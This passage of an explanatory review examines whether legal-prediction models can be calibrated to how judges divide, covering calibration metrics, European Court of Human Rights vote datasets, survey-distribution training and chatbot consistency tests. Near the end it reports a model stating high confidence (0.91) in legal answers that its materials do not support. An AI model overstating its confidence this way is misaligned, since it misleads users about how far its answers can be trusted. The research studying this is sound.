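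Xu and colleagues trained on soft labels from Strasbourg votes, and Steging and Zbiegień tried every other scheme in the table except smoothing. No published experiment appears to have used smoothed labels, paired opinions or a scoring-rule reward to teach a model how judges divide. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) trained a model on probabilities for a legal task, choosing the correct holding of a case. But those probabilities came from another AI model, so they measured that model's uncertainty rather than disagreement among judges.

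### Calibrated to what?

Researchers most often test confidence calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were correct, then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share correct − average confidence|.

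A model's calibration score depends on which answers count as correct. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) object to using the majority's answer when people genuinely disagree. They imagine an "oracle" that always predicts the exact distribution of human answers. Its most likely answer matches the majority's, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever people disagree. Expected calibration error (ECE) counts this gap between accuracy and confidence as miscalibration.

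On sentence pairs with 100 human answers each, the oracle had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model. In the earlier example where every case ends 5–2, the model that gives the winning side 71% has an ECE of 0.29, and the one that gives it 100% has an ECE of zero.

The argument is right about annotators, whose majority is usually just a convenient summary, but it needs qualifying for courts, where the majority decides the case. Expected calibration error (ECE) measured against the ruling is a fair test of a forecast of that ruling, but not of a number meant to describe how the judges split.

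*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) adapts expected calibration error (ECE) by comparing the average prediction in each bin with the average soft label. The model that gives 71% in the 5–2 court then has an error of zero. In Leznik's simulation, a perfect model tested against labels rounded to 0 or 1 had an ECE of about 0.115, whether there were 500 cases or 10,000.

Rounding causes that permanent error. Ordinary ECE averages outcomes within bins, which Leznik overlooks when he suggests that it penalises a correct 51% because each single outcome is 0 or 1. If one vote were chosen at random from each of many 5–2 cases, about 71% of those votes would favour a violation, so ordinary ECE would also approach zero for the correct model.

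Both versions can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose half the cases end 7–0 and half 3–4, and a model predicts a vote share of 0.714 for all of them. The average vote share is also 0.714, so SMECE is zero even though every prediction is wrong.

### Measuring each case

Baan and colleagues therefore compare the prediction with the human answers one case at a time. Their main measure, DistCE, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. For a yes-or-no question, this equals |*q* − *p*|. A prediction of 0.95 for the newspaper case has a DistCE of 0.24.

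If a share *p* of the judges vote for one side, the entropy of the vote is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is zero for a 7–0 vote, 0.41 for 6–1, 0.60 for 5–2 and 0.68 for 4–3. It is the same for 5–2 and 2–5, so it measures how contested a case is but not which side is ahead. Singh and colleagues also check whether a model's entropy correlates with that of the human answers across cases. Training on soft labels made this correlation 61% stronger on average.

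*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) prefers KL divergence to ECE because ECE considers only the model's most likely answer. KL divergence also penalizes false certainty more than DistCE does. If a model gives a violation a 100% chance and one judge dissents, the KL divergence is infinite, while DistCE on a seven-judge panel is only 0.14. Yet in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Plank found that most papers proposing new methods for learning from disagreement still tested them against single labels.

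An average over all cases can also hide a model's failure to predict splits, which is the failure that matters most here. About 93% of the votes in Xu and colleagues' data were unanimous, and roughly 60% of the split Chamber votes had only one dissenter. A model that always gave the winning side 100% would have an average DistCE of about 0.015, even though it never predicted a split. Xu and colleagues sensibly report split and unanimous cases separately.

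### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence after training. It divides the model's raw scores by a number *T* before they are converted into probabilities. Researchers choose *T* using cases held back from training. For a yes-or-no question, the method divides the logarithm of the odds by *T*, so a value above 1 moves every probability towards 50% without changing which answer is more likely.

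Xu and colleagues' adjustment used a temperature of 5.5, which lowers a confidence of 95% to 63%. For a 5–2 case, that reduces DistCE from 0.24 to 0.08. But if the model also gave 95% in a 7–0 case, DistCE there rises from 0.05 to 0.37. The adjustment makes the model less confident in every case but no better at telling these two apart. Xu and colleagues saw this pattern in their results and rightly did not count the lower DistCE on split cases as better human calibration.

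Temperature scaling also can't correct for an artificial mix of outcomes. Steging and Zbiegień trained on equal numbers of each outcome, although 87% of Chamber cases in their training period ended in a violation. A case with a 50% chance of a violation in the balanced data would have about an 87% chance in the original mix. Dividing by *T* leaves 50% at 50%, so the researcher would have to shift the odds to match the original mix.

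### When the panel is too small to test the model

Each of these scores compares the model with the judges who sat, who are only a small sample of the pool. Suppose 70% of a pool would find a violation, and a court draws three judges who vote independently. The possible results are:

| Judges finding a violation | Vote share | Chance | DistCE of a model that gives 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 34.3% | 0.30 |
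| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 44.1% | 0.03 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 18.9% | 0.37 |
| 0 of 3 | 0.00 | 2.7% | 0.70 |

A third of panels unanimously find a violation. The model predicts the pool's division exactly, but its average DistCE is still 0.21. The average falls to 0.14 with seven judges, 0.09 with seventeen, and 0.04 with 100. Testing on more cases doesn't lower these averages, because DistCE counts errors in both directions as positive.

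Worse, the correct model doesn't get the best score. A model that gave 0.667 for every such case would have an average DistCE of 0.195, slightly better than the 0.206 for the model that gives 0.70. If only one judge's vote were known, the best-scoring prediction would be 100%. Baan and colleagues call DistCE a proper scoring rule, which is true if the distribution of the whole pool is known. It isn't true for a small sample, because the prediction with the smallest average distance is the median result, not the mean.

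The Brier score doesn't have this flaw. Its average against the vote share of *n* judges is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n,

where *p* is the pool's share, so the correct prediction always wins. The second term is sampling noise, and with at least two judges a researcher can remove it on average by subtracting *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) from each case's score, where *s* is the panel's vote share. For a 5–2 vote the correction is 0.034.

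For the same reason, cross-entropy training on panels' soft labels is safe even though each label is a rough estimate. Over many similar cases, it moves the model's predictions towards the share of judges in the pool who would vote each way. All of this assumes that judges vote independently and dissent whenever they disagree. If they conceal disagreement, training will move predictions towards the published votes instead, and the test will favour predictions that match those votes.

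### Matching the score to the question

| Question | What to compare | Suitable scores |
|---|---|---|
| What will the court rule? | The probability of each outcome, with the ruling | Brier or log score; ECE as a check on calibration |
| How far do judges divide? | The predicted share, with the judges' votes | Brier or log score; DistCE only with large panels; entropy correlation to check whether the model can rank cases by how contested they are |
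| How sure is the model of its own answer? | The stated confidence, with how accurate the answer was | Brier score or ECE if the answer is right or wrong; log score on whole vote counts if the answer is a share |

The last row needs care when the answer is itself a share, because "About 70% of judges would find a violation" may be a well-supported estimate or a guess. In Lail's test with dice, the model's stated confidence was slightly higher where its errors were larger, with a rank correlation of 0.22. Lail's own estimate of the model's ignorance correlated with the errors much more strongly, at 0.66.

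Court votes can test such an estimate if the model also reports how much evidence supports it, in the same units as Lail's λ. An estimate of 70% backed by evidence equivalent to only two votes leaves the pool's true share very uncertain, and implies a 32% chance that a seven-judge panel will unanimously find a violation. If the evidence is equivalent to fifty votes, that chance is 10%. The log score over several hundred vote counts can show which is right, though a single ruling can't.

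## What happened when models were trained on judges' votes?

Two published experiments have tried these methods on the European Court of Human Rights, and neither produced a model that could describe how its judges split. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because both experiments used small language models of a kind older than chatbots, with 100 to 150 million parameters, and both had very few cases for the most important test.

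### A dataset of Strasbourg votes

Xu and colleagues ran the earlier experiment, the first to systematically compare a legal model's probabilities with judges' votes. Strasbourg judgments announce each vote in a nearly standard phrase, such as "Holds, by nine votes to eight", so the researchers could extract the counts with search patterns. They checked the patterns by hand against 20 cases, corrected them, and checked them against 20 more. The patterns' F1, a score out of 100 that is lowered by both missed votes and false matches, rose from 81 to 98.

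The SV-ECHR dataset contains about 11,000 cases and 17,604 alleged violations, since an applicant can complain under more than one article of the Convention. Judges split on 1,207 of the alleged violations, or 7%, usually with a single dissenter. The training cases date from 2001 to 2016 and the test cases from 2017 to 2019, so the model had to predict later rulings from earlier ones.

Correcting errors in the court's records improved results more than training on the judges' votes did. The researchers corrected the allegation in 2,719 training entries and the outcome in 292. A model trained on the corrected records scored an F1 of 68 on alleged violations, up from 64 when trained on the older version.

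### What goes with a close vote

Xu and colleagues also asked why the judges disagreed. They adapted a general list of reasons why annotators disagree and worked with a legal expert to find features in the court's records that could serve as proxies for some of those reasons.

| Possible cause | Example | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Open legal norms | The Convention's deliberately flexible wording | The court lists the judgment as a "key case" |
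| Complicated case files | Inconsistent accounts of the facts | None |
| Social and political context | No settled rule on who counts as "vulnerable" | A vulnerable applicant; a state with a high reputation |
| Judges' values and backgrounds | Two judges rank the same values differently | A Grand Chamber of seventeen judges |
| Change over time | The case law moves on | None |
| Carelessness | A judge misreads the file | None, because the researchers expected it to be rare |

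For each stand-in, they compared the average entropy of the votes with and without the feature. Higher entropy means a more even split. In the results below, the t-value is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error. The p-value is the chance of a t-value at least that far from zero if the feature made no difference.

| Feature | Entropy without it | Entropy with it | t-value | Reported p-value |
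|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Chamber | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.61 | 0.11 |
| High-reputation state | 0.48 | 0.51 | −4.28 | 0.00002 |
| Vulnerable applicant | 0.50 | 0.62 | −1.89 | 0.006 |
| Key case | 0.50 | 0.48 | 2.46 | 0.002 |

The reported p-value for vulnerable applicants, 0.006, doesn't match its t-value. A t-value of −1.89 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, so the reported figure may have a misplaced decimal point, and the result isn't significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The test also covered only complaints under Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment. The p-value for key cases doesn't match its t-value either. A t-value of 2.46 corresponds to about 0.014, but that result is still significant.

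The best-supported difference is for high-reputation states, and it is small. Going from 6–1 to 5–2 raises the entropy by 0.19, so a difference of 0.03 equals about one extra dissenter in every six split votes. The researchers classed western, Nordic and Mediterranean states as high-reputation, and eastern and central European states as low-reputation. The difference may arise simply because complaints against the first group are closer on the law. The researchers conclude that disagreement comes mainly from the social and political context of cases. This is plausible, but these tests support it only weakly.

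The averages also show that the tests must have left out unanimous votes. Those make up 93% of the data and have an entropy of zero, so including them would have pulled every average below 0.05. The tests therefore compare how evenly judges split when they disagree, and can't show which cases make them disagree. This matters most for the Grand Chamber, where a lone dissenter produces a 16–1 vote with an entropy of only 0.22, about half that of a 6–1 vote. The Grand Chamber could split far more often than a Chamber and still show no difference on this test.

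Judges disagreed slightly less on key cases than on other cases, contrary to what the researchers expected. Experts they consulted suggested that the court chooses its key cases after the ruling and prefers ones on which the judges largely agreed.

### Split cases were harder to predict

The model was LegalBERT, a version of Google's early language model BERT that other researchers had trained on legal texts. It took as input the facts of a case and the articles the state had allegedly violated, and estimated the probability that each had been violated. Xu and colleagues did not test large language models, partly for lack of computing power and partly because there was no agreed way to measure such models' calibration.

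With ordinary majority labels, the model's F1 was 69 on unanimous votes and 54 on split ones. Tossing a coin would score about 50 if half the complaints succeeded, so the model did little better than chance on split votes.

The researchers also measured how much the facts had helped. They trained a copy of the model on blank texts, so it could learn only how often each kind of complaint succeeds, and compared the probabilities the two models gave to the court's actual ruling. On unanimous votes, reading the facts typically multiplied that probability by about 1.7. On split votes, it reduced the probability by about 8%, so the model would have done slightly better without the facts.

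Split cases were therefore harder for the model, as one would hope. But among the split cases, difficulty was not significantly correlated with how evenly the judges had divided (correlation −0.07, p = 0.48). With 112 split votes in the test data, the true correlation could lie between about −0.25 and 0.12, which rules out a strong link but not a modest one. Most of those votes probably also had a single dissenter, so the evenness of the splits would have varied little, making any link harder to detect.

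### Soft labels barely helped

Xu and colleagues then retrained the model on soft labels and, separately, applied temperature scaling to the original model. The table gives DistCE, the distance between the predicted probability and the vote share, in percentage points. Lower is better for both DistCE and the calibration error (ECE), which here applies to the model's confidence in the ruling.

| Measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | Temperature scaling |
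|---|---|---|---|
| F1, unanimous votes | 69.3 | 67.3 | 69.3 |
| F1, split votes | 53.7 | 46.2 | 53.7 |
| DistCE, unanimous votes | 25.1 | 24.7 | 37.2 |
| DistCE, split votes | 41.0 | 40.7 | 28.3 |
| DistCE, all votes | 26.2 | 25.8 | 36.6 |
| ECE, all votes | 23.8 | 22.3 | 3.0 |

On split votes, soft labels reduced the distance from 41.0 to 40.7, much less than the variation between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. One reason is that the two sets of training labels were almost the same. They differed only when the vote was split, which happened for 960 of the 14,513 alleged violations in the training data, and a 6–1 vote lowers the label only from 1 to 0.86.

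F1 on split votes fell by more than seven points, but that may be due to chance. On another 135 split votes, from a set the researchers used for tuning, soft labels raised F1 from 42 to 45 and cut the distance from 40.9 to 35.4. These cases were closer in time to the training data than the test cases were. The researchers suggest that some questions that divided the judges during the training years may have become settled law by the time of the test.

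The test set's 112 split votes are too few to measure a model's accuracy on such votes precisely. If a model is right about half the time, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. The researchers trained the model three times, but this didn't narrow the margin because all three versions were tested on the same 112 votes. Narrowing it to five points would take about 385 split votes. If about 7% of alleged violations produce a split vote, that would require a test set of roughly 5,400 alleged violations.

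### Why temperature scaling looked better

Temperature scaling cut the distance on split votes by almost 13 points but raised the distance on all votes by 10. The earlier example, in which scaling lowers a confidence of 95% to 63%, explains why if it also covers cases where the model favours the wrong side.

| Vote, and the side the model favoured | DistCE at 95% | DistCE at 63% |
|---|---|---|
| 7–0, the judges' side | 5 | 37 |
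| 7–0, the opposite side | 95 | 63 |
| 6–1, the majority's side | 9 | 23 |
| 6–1, the minority's side | 81 | 49 |

Lower confidence helps when the model has picked the wrong side and hurts when it has picked the right one, even in a 6–1 case. On split votes, this model picked the wrong side often enough that lower confidence helped overall. It was right more often on unanimous votes, which were thirteen times as common.

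The apparent success on split votes is about what a model could get by answering 50% to everything, with no knowledge of the cases. Such a model would come within 36 points of any split Chamber vote. If 60% of split votes were 6–1 and the rest were divided equally between 5–2 and 4–3, its average distance would be about 27 points, slightly better than the 28 that temperature scaling achieved.

The scaled model was much better at forecasting the ruling, though. Its calibration error fell from 24 to 3, which would help an applicant who only wants to know the chance of winning.

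### Nine ways to label a Chamber ruling

Steging and Zbiegień studied a different problem at the same court. The Grand Chamber can overturn a Chamber's ruling but rehears few cases, so in most cases nobody knows what it would have decided. They call this label indeterminacy, and distinguish it from the philosophical claim that the law has no single answer. Their experiment treats Grand Chamber rulings as correct and Chamber rulings as unknown.

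That choice is debatable, since it treats a Grand Chamber ruling as correct even if the vote was 9–8, and a Chamber ruling as uncertain even if the vote was 7–0. But it gives a clear way to compare labels. The researchers used complaints under Article 6, the right to a fair trial, and trained Longformer models on cases decided before 2015 to predict the later ones. Longformers can read longer documents than BERT. For each of nine labelling methods, the researchers trained seven models, each on a different sample with equal numbers of violations and non-violations.

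The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, on a scale from −100 to 100 where zero means predictions and rulings are unrelated. The last five methods use the judges' votes.

| How the method treats Chamber cases | Score on 34 Grand Chamber cases | Score on 871 Chamber cases |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the Chamber's ruling as the label | −4.7 | 14.4 |
| Leaves them out | 18.7 | 0.1 |
| Leaves them out, but gives more weight to Grand Chamber cases that resemble them | 23.1 | 1.2 |
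| Copies the label of the most similar Grand Chamber case | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Makes one copy per judge | −5.9 | 16.2 |
| Uses the vote share | 1.9 | 14.5 |
| Labels a violation if any judge found one | 1.4 | 11.6 |
| Labels no violation if any judge found none | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| Keeps unanimous cases only | 1.3 | 15.2 |

Leaving out Chamber cases scored best for predicting the Grand Chamber, but 34 test cases are too few to show that it is the best method. Getting one more case right raises the score by about six points, so the 28-point gap between this method and the usual one, which keeps the Chamber's ruling, comes to about five cases. A single model that guessed at random would score between −34 and 34 about 95% of the time, and all nine averages fall inside that range. Each average covers seven models, but all seven were tested on the same 34 cases, so averaging can't remove the effect of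 chance on which cases reached the Grand Chamber in those years.

Making one copy per judge and using the vote share give the same training loss, as explained earlier, yet their scores on the Grand Chamber cases differ by almost eight points. As a rough guide, then, a gap of that size between any of the other methods is weak evidence that one is better.

The 871 Chamber cases are a better test of whether votes help a model forecast Chamber rulings, and they show no sign of a benefit. The vote-based methods scored between 11.6 and 16.2, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary label. These results don't test the main reason for using a soft label, because the Matthews score depends only on whether each predicted outcome is correct. Steging and Zbiegień did not compare the models' probabilities with the vote shares.

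The experiment does show how much a prediction can depend on the labelling. The average prediction for the Chamber case mentioned earlier ranged from 0.02 to 0.93. The paper describes a second case with an equally large gap, between training on unanimous Chamber cases and training on weighted Grand Chamber cases. One of these two rulings had a single dissenter, and the researchers could find nothing in either case that explained the divergence.

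Predictions should change somewhat with the labels, since the labels measure different things. But that doesn't explain a gap of 0.91 when the overall scores are so low. The models had probably learned little about these cases that held up when the training data changed. Someone told that a case is "93% likely to be a violation" would need to know which label the model was trained on, and should also doubt whether the model has learned much about the case.

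### Newer models trained on court data

No later study appears to have trained a model to match a court's vote shares. Stiglitz's Supreme Court model was trained on the votes of individual justices, but its purpose was to forecast them. The closest recent work on other courts uses far larger models and different labels.

When Sójka and colleagues replaced the judge in each employment case with each of 32 others, the prediction changed by an average KL divergence of 0.055 if the prompt supplied the judge's identity and 0.141 if a separate component did. Both versions started from the same 26-billion-parameter model and were trained on the same rulings. Such a model's estimate of how much judges disagree therefore depends heavily on how its builders supply the judge's identity.

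*Commit or Abstain?* gives some idea of what a modern model can learn from labels that are probabilities. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 10,000 items labelled with another model's probabilities about case holdings. Its accuracy rose from 44% to 64%, almost exactly that of the other model, and its calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.025. Training on the correct answers instead gave nearly the same calibration error, 0.023, and a higher accuracy of 75%. SV-ECHR has more than 10,000 training entries, so the total amount of data may not be the obstacle. But every item in *Commit or Abstain?* came with an informative probability, whereas more than nine in ten Strasbourg votes are unanimous.

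### Training on people's answers outside law

Researchers have had much more success with opinion surveys, where thousands of people answer the same question and disagreement is normal. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. They used what amount to soft labels, since the label for each question was the distribution of answers within a group, such as people living in the South.

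The tests used Pew questions about new topics and the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The score is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted answers would have to shift along the scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely" to match the real ones. For a yes-or-no question, it equals DistCE. The table compares each trained model with the best result from prompting the same model without training.

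| Model | New Pew topics, prompted | New Pew topics, trained | General Social Survey, prompted | General Social Survey, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Giving every answer the same probability would produce a distance of 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the General Social Survey. Sampling error in the surveys alone would produce a distance of about 0.03. Training removed 32–40% of the distance on new Pew topics and 34–42% on the General Social Survey, but still left every model well short of the best possible score. The gains were nearly as large for groups left out of the training data, such as particular age groups.

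The largest model began well ahead of the others, but after training it was only slightly better on the Pew questions than models a tenth of its size. If the same held for courts, replacing LegalBERT with a much larger model would help less than finding better data. Courts may differ, though, because a survey question is one sentence long, while a Strasbourg case file can run to many pages, and a small model may not be able to follow it at all.

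Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, found a similar gain with a much smaller model, Llama-3.2 1B. On unseen questions from a set of 1,506, training cut the average distance from people's answers from 0.22 to 0.13. Using one temperature for all questions reduced it only to 0.17. Training on a single topic nearly always brought the model closer to people's answers on other topics too, especially related ones, such as from politics to trust in institutions. After training, however, the model was less accurate on a general-knowledge test in almost all of the 15 subjects that Jo reports.

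*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes a simple regression that adjusts a language model's predicted distribution afterwards, which can make retraining the model unnecessary. When the researchers fitted the regression on two surveys and applied it to a third, the adjusted predictions were closer to people's answers in 85.5% to 92.8% of settings, depending on which survey they had held back. The improvement was larger when they had examples from the same survey.

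*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) used the most varied training data, with more than 90 tasks that have many acceptable answers, from opinion polls to poems and random draws. The model read a description of a task followed by many individual answers in random order, and learned to predict each answer from those before it, rather than copying a distribution it was given. This resembles training on one judge's vote at a time, with the advantage that the model also learns to revise its estimate as more answers come in.

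Researchers tested three models with between 8 and 14 billion parameters on seven datasets from new sources. Compared with the same model before any chat training, the method brought predictions closer to the target distribution in 10 of 21 comparisons, made no significant difference in 10, and made one worse. The ordinary chat versions did far worse than either, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure related to KL divergence) of 0.228, compared with 0.083 for the models before chat training and 0.069 after the new method. Applying the same training to the chat versions also brought the average down to 0.069, so the damage seems reversible. But the resulting models generally did worse than chat versions on standard tests of ability and often ignored precise instructions, such as word limits.

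Even outside law, predicting which items divide people is harder than matching average distributions. Singh and colleagues had 100 human answers for each pair of sentences. With majority labels, the correlation between the model's entropy and that of the human answers was only 0.13. Soft labels raised it to 0.28, but a model with that correlation would still often be confident about questions that divide people.

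The survey results also suggest how much data such training may need. Suh and colleagues got 72–78% of the total improvement by training on a random quarter of their data. But that quarter contained roughly 17,500 answer distributions, about eighteen times the number of split votes in the SV-ECHR training set, and most of them summarise many more than seven people's answers.

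## Do current language models recognise contested legal questions?

Most people who ask a language model a legal question use a general-purpose chatbot rather than a model trained on vote shares. The chatbot might recognise a contested question, since its training text probably includes many dissents and much commentary on divided courts. If so, it might answer contested questions less consistently or with less stated confidence. Researchers have looked for signs like these, but rarely on questions where they also knew how judges had divided.

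### Twenty answers to the same question

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used 500 US federal appeals in which one of the three judges dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each case into five paragraphs, three of facts and one for each side's best arguments. They told it to change the names, make the two sides equally strong and give no hint of who had won. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win, 20 times for each case.

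The researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always output the highest-scoring next word. The same question should then always get the same answer, but often it didn't.

| Model | Questions on which the 20 answers differed | Answers that matched the court's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair differed only in how they weighed the arguments. In a commercial speech case, for example, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and each model sometimes concluded that it did and sometimes that it didn't.

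Every case in the experiment was a 2–1 decision, so the results can't show whether the models wavered because the law was unclear. The experiment didn't measure how often GPT-4o would have changed its answer on unanimous cases. Suppose that 8% of appeals have a dissent, roughly the rate for published federal decisions. If GPT-4o wavered on only 10% of unanimous cases, a wavering answer would raise the chance of a dissent from 8% to 27%. If it wavered on 43% of them, as it did on the split decisions, the chance would stay at 8%.

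The limited indirect evidence isn't encouraging. If contested law caused the wavering, the three models should have wavered on many of the same questions. All three wavered on 24 questions, about twice as many as expected by chance, but the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18, so most of the instability was specific to each model. This is only weak evidence against a link between contested law and instability, because a stronger link might have appeared in a set of cases that ranged from easy to hard.

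The measure is also crude, since it treats a 19-to-1 split the same as a 10-to-10 split. And the cause may have little to do with law. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suspect tiny differences in how the companies' servers order and round their arithmetic. Such a difference could change which of two nearly tied words the model picks early in a long analysis, and the rest of the analysis might then differ.

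These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well answer more consistently. But consistent answers wouldn't show that a model can tell contested questions from settled ones. If a model gives one party 51% and the other 49%, and has to answer in one word at temperature zero, it will name the party with 51% every time.

### Why repeated answers are not a poll of judges

At a higher temperature, that model would sometimes name the other party. One could then ask it the same question a hundred times and treat the split in its answers as an estimate of how judges would divide. The trouble is that the split depends on a setting the user chooses, which changes the odds in the same way as temperature scaling. If a model gives "yes" a 70% probability in the newspaper case, the share of "yes" answers will be:

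| Temperature | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 60% |

The judges' division is the same in every row. A temperature of 1 is the most defensible setting because it reproduces the model's own probabilities, but those are still the probabilities of one system. A thousand answers would measure the model's 70% to within about three points, but if judges in fact divide 95 to 5, that precise figure would still be far from the judges' division. Judges differ in experience, method and values, whereas the thousand answers come from one set of learned numbers applied to one text and differ only by chance.

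Sampling could still work if training brought the model's probabilities close to the human distribution. Sorensen and colleagues partly achieved this for opinion polls and similar tasks, but the ordinary chat versions of their models did much worse. A researcher would therefore need to check the samples against real votes before trusting them.

### Changing the wording

A language model's answer about whether an insurance policy covers an accident shouldn't depend on whether the question ends "yes or no" or "no or yes". Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompting from the bench*, after Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, had asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute over a trampoline. They gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes, with each dispute worded nine ways. Some wordings reversed the order of the options, and others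 asked whether the model agreed, or disagreed, that the policy covered the loss.

All nine wordings produced the same verdict in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. That figure overstates the models' inconsistency. In one wording, the question is whether the reader disagrees that the person is *not* covered, which would confuse many people, and four of the nine wordings account for two-thirds of the minority verdicts. Without those four, the verdicts were still unanimous in only a third of the combinations. Several of the models were also small, and three of them gave the same answer to all 138 disputes under the plainest wording. GPT-4, the best of the group, gave the same verdict to at least eight of the nine wordings in about half of the disputes.

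The comparison between GPT-4 and people is more useful for contested questions. About 30 people had judged each dispute in an earlier study, and the researchers compared the share who thought the policy covered the loss with GPT-4's probability that it did. Under the plainest wording, GPT-4's probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in those shares, but they were much too extreme. On the best-fit line, about 30% of people thought the policy covered the loss when GPT-4's probability was zero, and only about 82% thought so when it was 100%.

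GPT-4's probabilities carried information about which way people leaned, but overstated how far they agreed. In one dispute, however, it strongly favoured coverage when only 17% of people did. A sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The insurance policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". The people surveyed were ordinary readers, and judges might divide differently.

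Newer models' answers seem to change less when a question is reworded. Purushothama and colleagues cite a follow-up by Petersen and others, who found that GPT-5 answered fairly consistently when it reasoned first. Its answers still didn't correlate well with people's judgments, so a model can evidently become more consistent without getting better at representing disagreement.

Only one small study tests how rewording a question affects a model's answers in cases where judges disagreed about whether the law was clear. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) uses eight decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, in which the result depended on whether a text was ambiguous. For each case, Scher gave GPT-4 Turbo 100 paraphrases of the question and asked for its confidence, from 0 to 100, in one reading of the text. Scher treated an average near 0 or 100 as a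 finding that the text was clear, and an average near the middle as a finding that it was ambiguous.

In three of the cases, the judges disagreed about whether the text was ambiguous, and GPT-4 Turbo treated it as clear in all three. In one, about a rule issued by an acting official who had held the post improperly, the lowest of the 100 scores was 99.79. In another, about who owes unpaid estate tax, the model assigned near-certainty to a reading that the majority had rejected. Scher's comparison still counts this as a match, because the majority and the model both treated the text as clear.

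In three other cases, the scores jumped between 0, 50 and 100 as the wording changed. According to Scher, the judges in all three agreed about whether the text was ambiguous, and in two they agreed that it was not. So the scores changed with the wording in three cases where the judges agreed, but not in at least two of the three where they disagreed. A user would want the opposite, though a test of one old model on eight cases can't establish a pattern.

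### A dispute over flipped verdicts

In 2024 Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argued that language models could help courts interpret contracts. One of their critics, Jonathan Choi, tried more than 2,000 slight variations of a legal question. According to Scher, Choi found that GPT-4o was completely confident in one answer for some variations and in the opposite answer for others.

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, answer the critics with a task that has a known answer. They removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it. Lay readers were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time, and the models 88% of the time. The paper also reports that models with different training and prompts kept giving the same answer.

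Both sides can be right, because the tasks differ. The rest of a contract contains clues to a missing term, and the term often follows market practice, so the models usually have a strong answer to converge on. The models were almost perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% accurate when the parties had chosen something unusual. Stability on such a task is good evidence that models can read contracts, but little evidence of how they behave when competent readers with the whole text still disagree.

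Scher describes an earlier test in which the same two scholars repeatedly asked models whether a loan agreement allowed early repayment. The models consistently answered that it clearly did not, although the court had held that the agreement was ambiguous. Someone who checked only whether the answer changed between runs would have concluded that the question was easy.

### Stated confidence

Researchers can also ask a model how sure it is, instead of inferring doubt from changes in its answers. *Commit or Abstain?* includes a pilot of this kind with GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model available in October 2026. The model read a passage in which a court cites an earlier case, then chose which of five statements described what the earlier case had decided, or answered that none did. In some items, the researcher had replaced the right statement with a similar one from another case, so "none" was correct.

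GPT-6 Luna chose a wrong statement in 60% of those altered items, with an average stated confidence of 0.91 in these choices. Its calibration error across all 1,000 pilot items was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer.

These questions were not contested, because each had one correct response. But the pilot does show a current model confidently giving a legal answer that its materials don't support, and this behaviour would probably persist when the materials supported two answers.

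When the researcher treated every answer with a stated confidence below 0.90 as an abstention, wrong choices fell to about the level achieved by using a decision model as a check. The model's stated confidence was far too high, but higher confidence still went with better answers. A user can therefore correct for the overconfidence by finding the right cut-off, given enough examples with known answers. This would work for contested questions only if the model is at least somewhat less confident on them than on settled ones.

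### Items that divided legal experts

*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, a French study by Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), is relevant to that condition. It examined whether passages from court decisions apply articles of the French Civil Code without naming them. Two legally trained annotators labelled 1,015 pairs of passage and article and disagreed on 339, which a third expert then settled.

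The best system, which combined four language models, made more mistakes on the pairs the annotators had disagreed about. Where the final label was "no", it wrongly answered "yes" for 14.3% of the disputed pairs and 8.4% of the others. Its calibration error was 0.30 on disputed pairs and 0.15 on the rest. The models' confidence reportedly stayed high on the disputed pairs, even when their answers were wrong.

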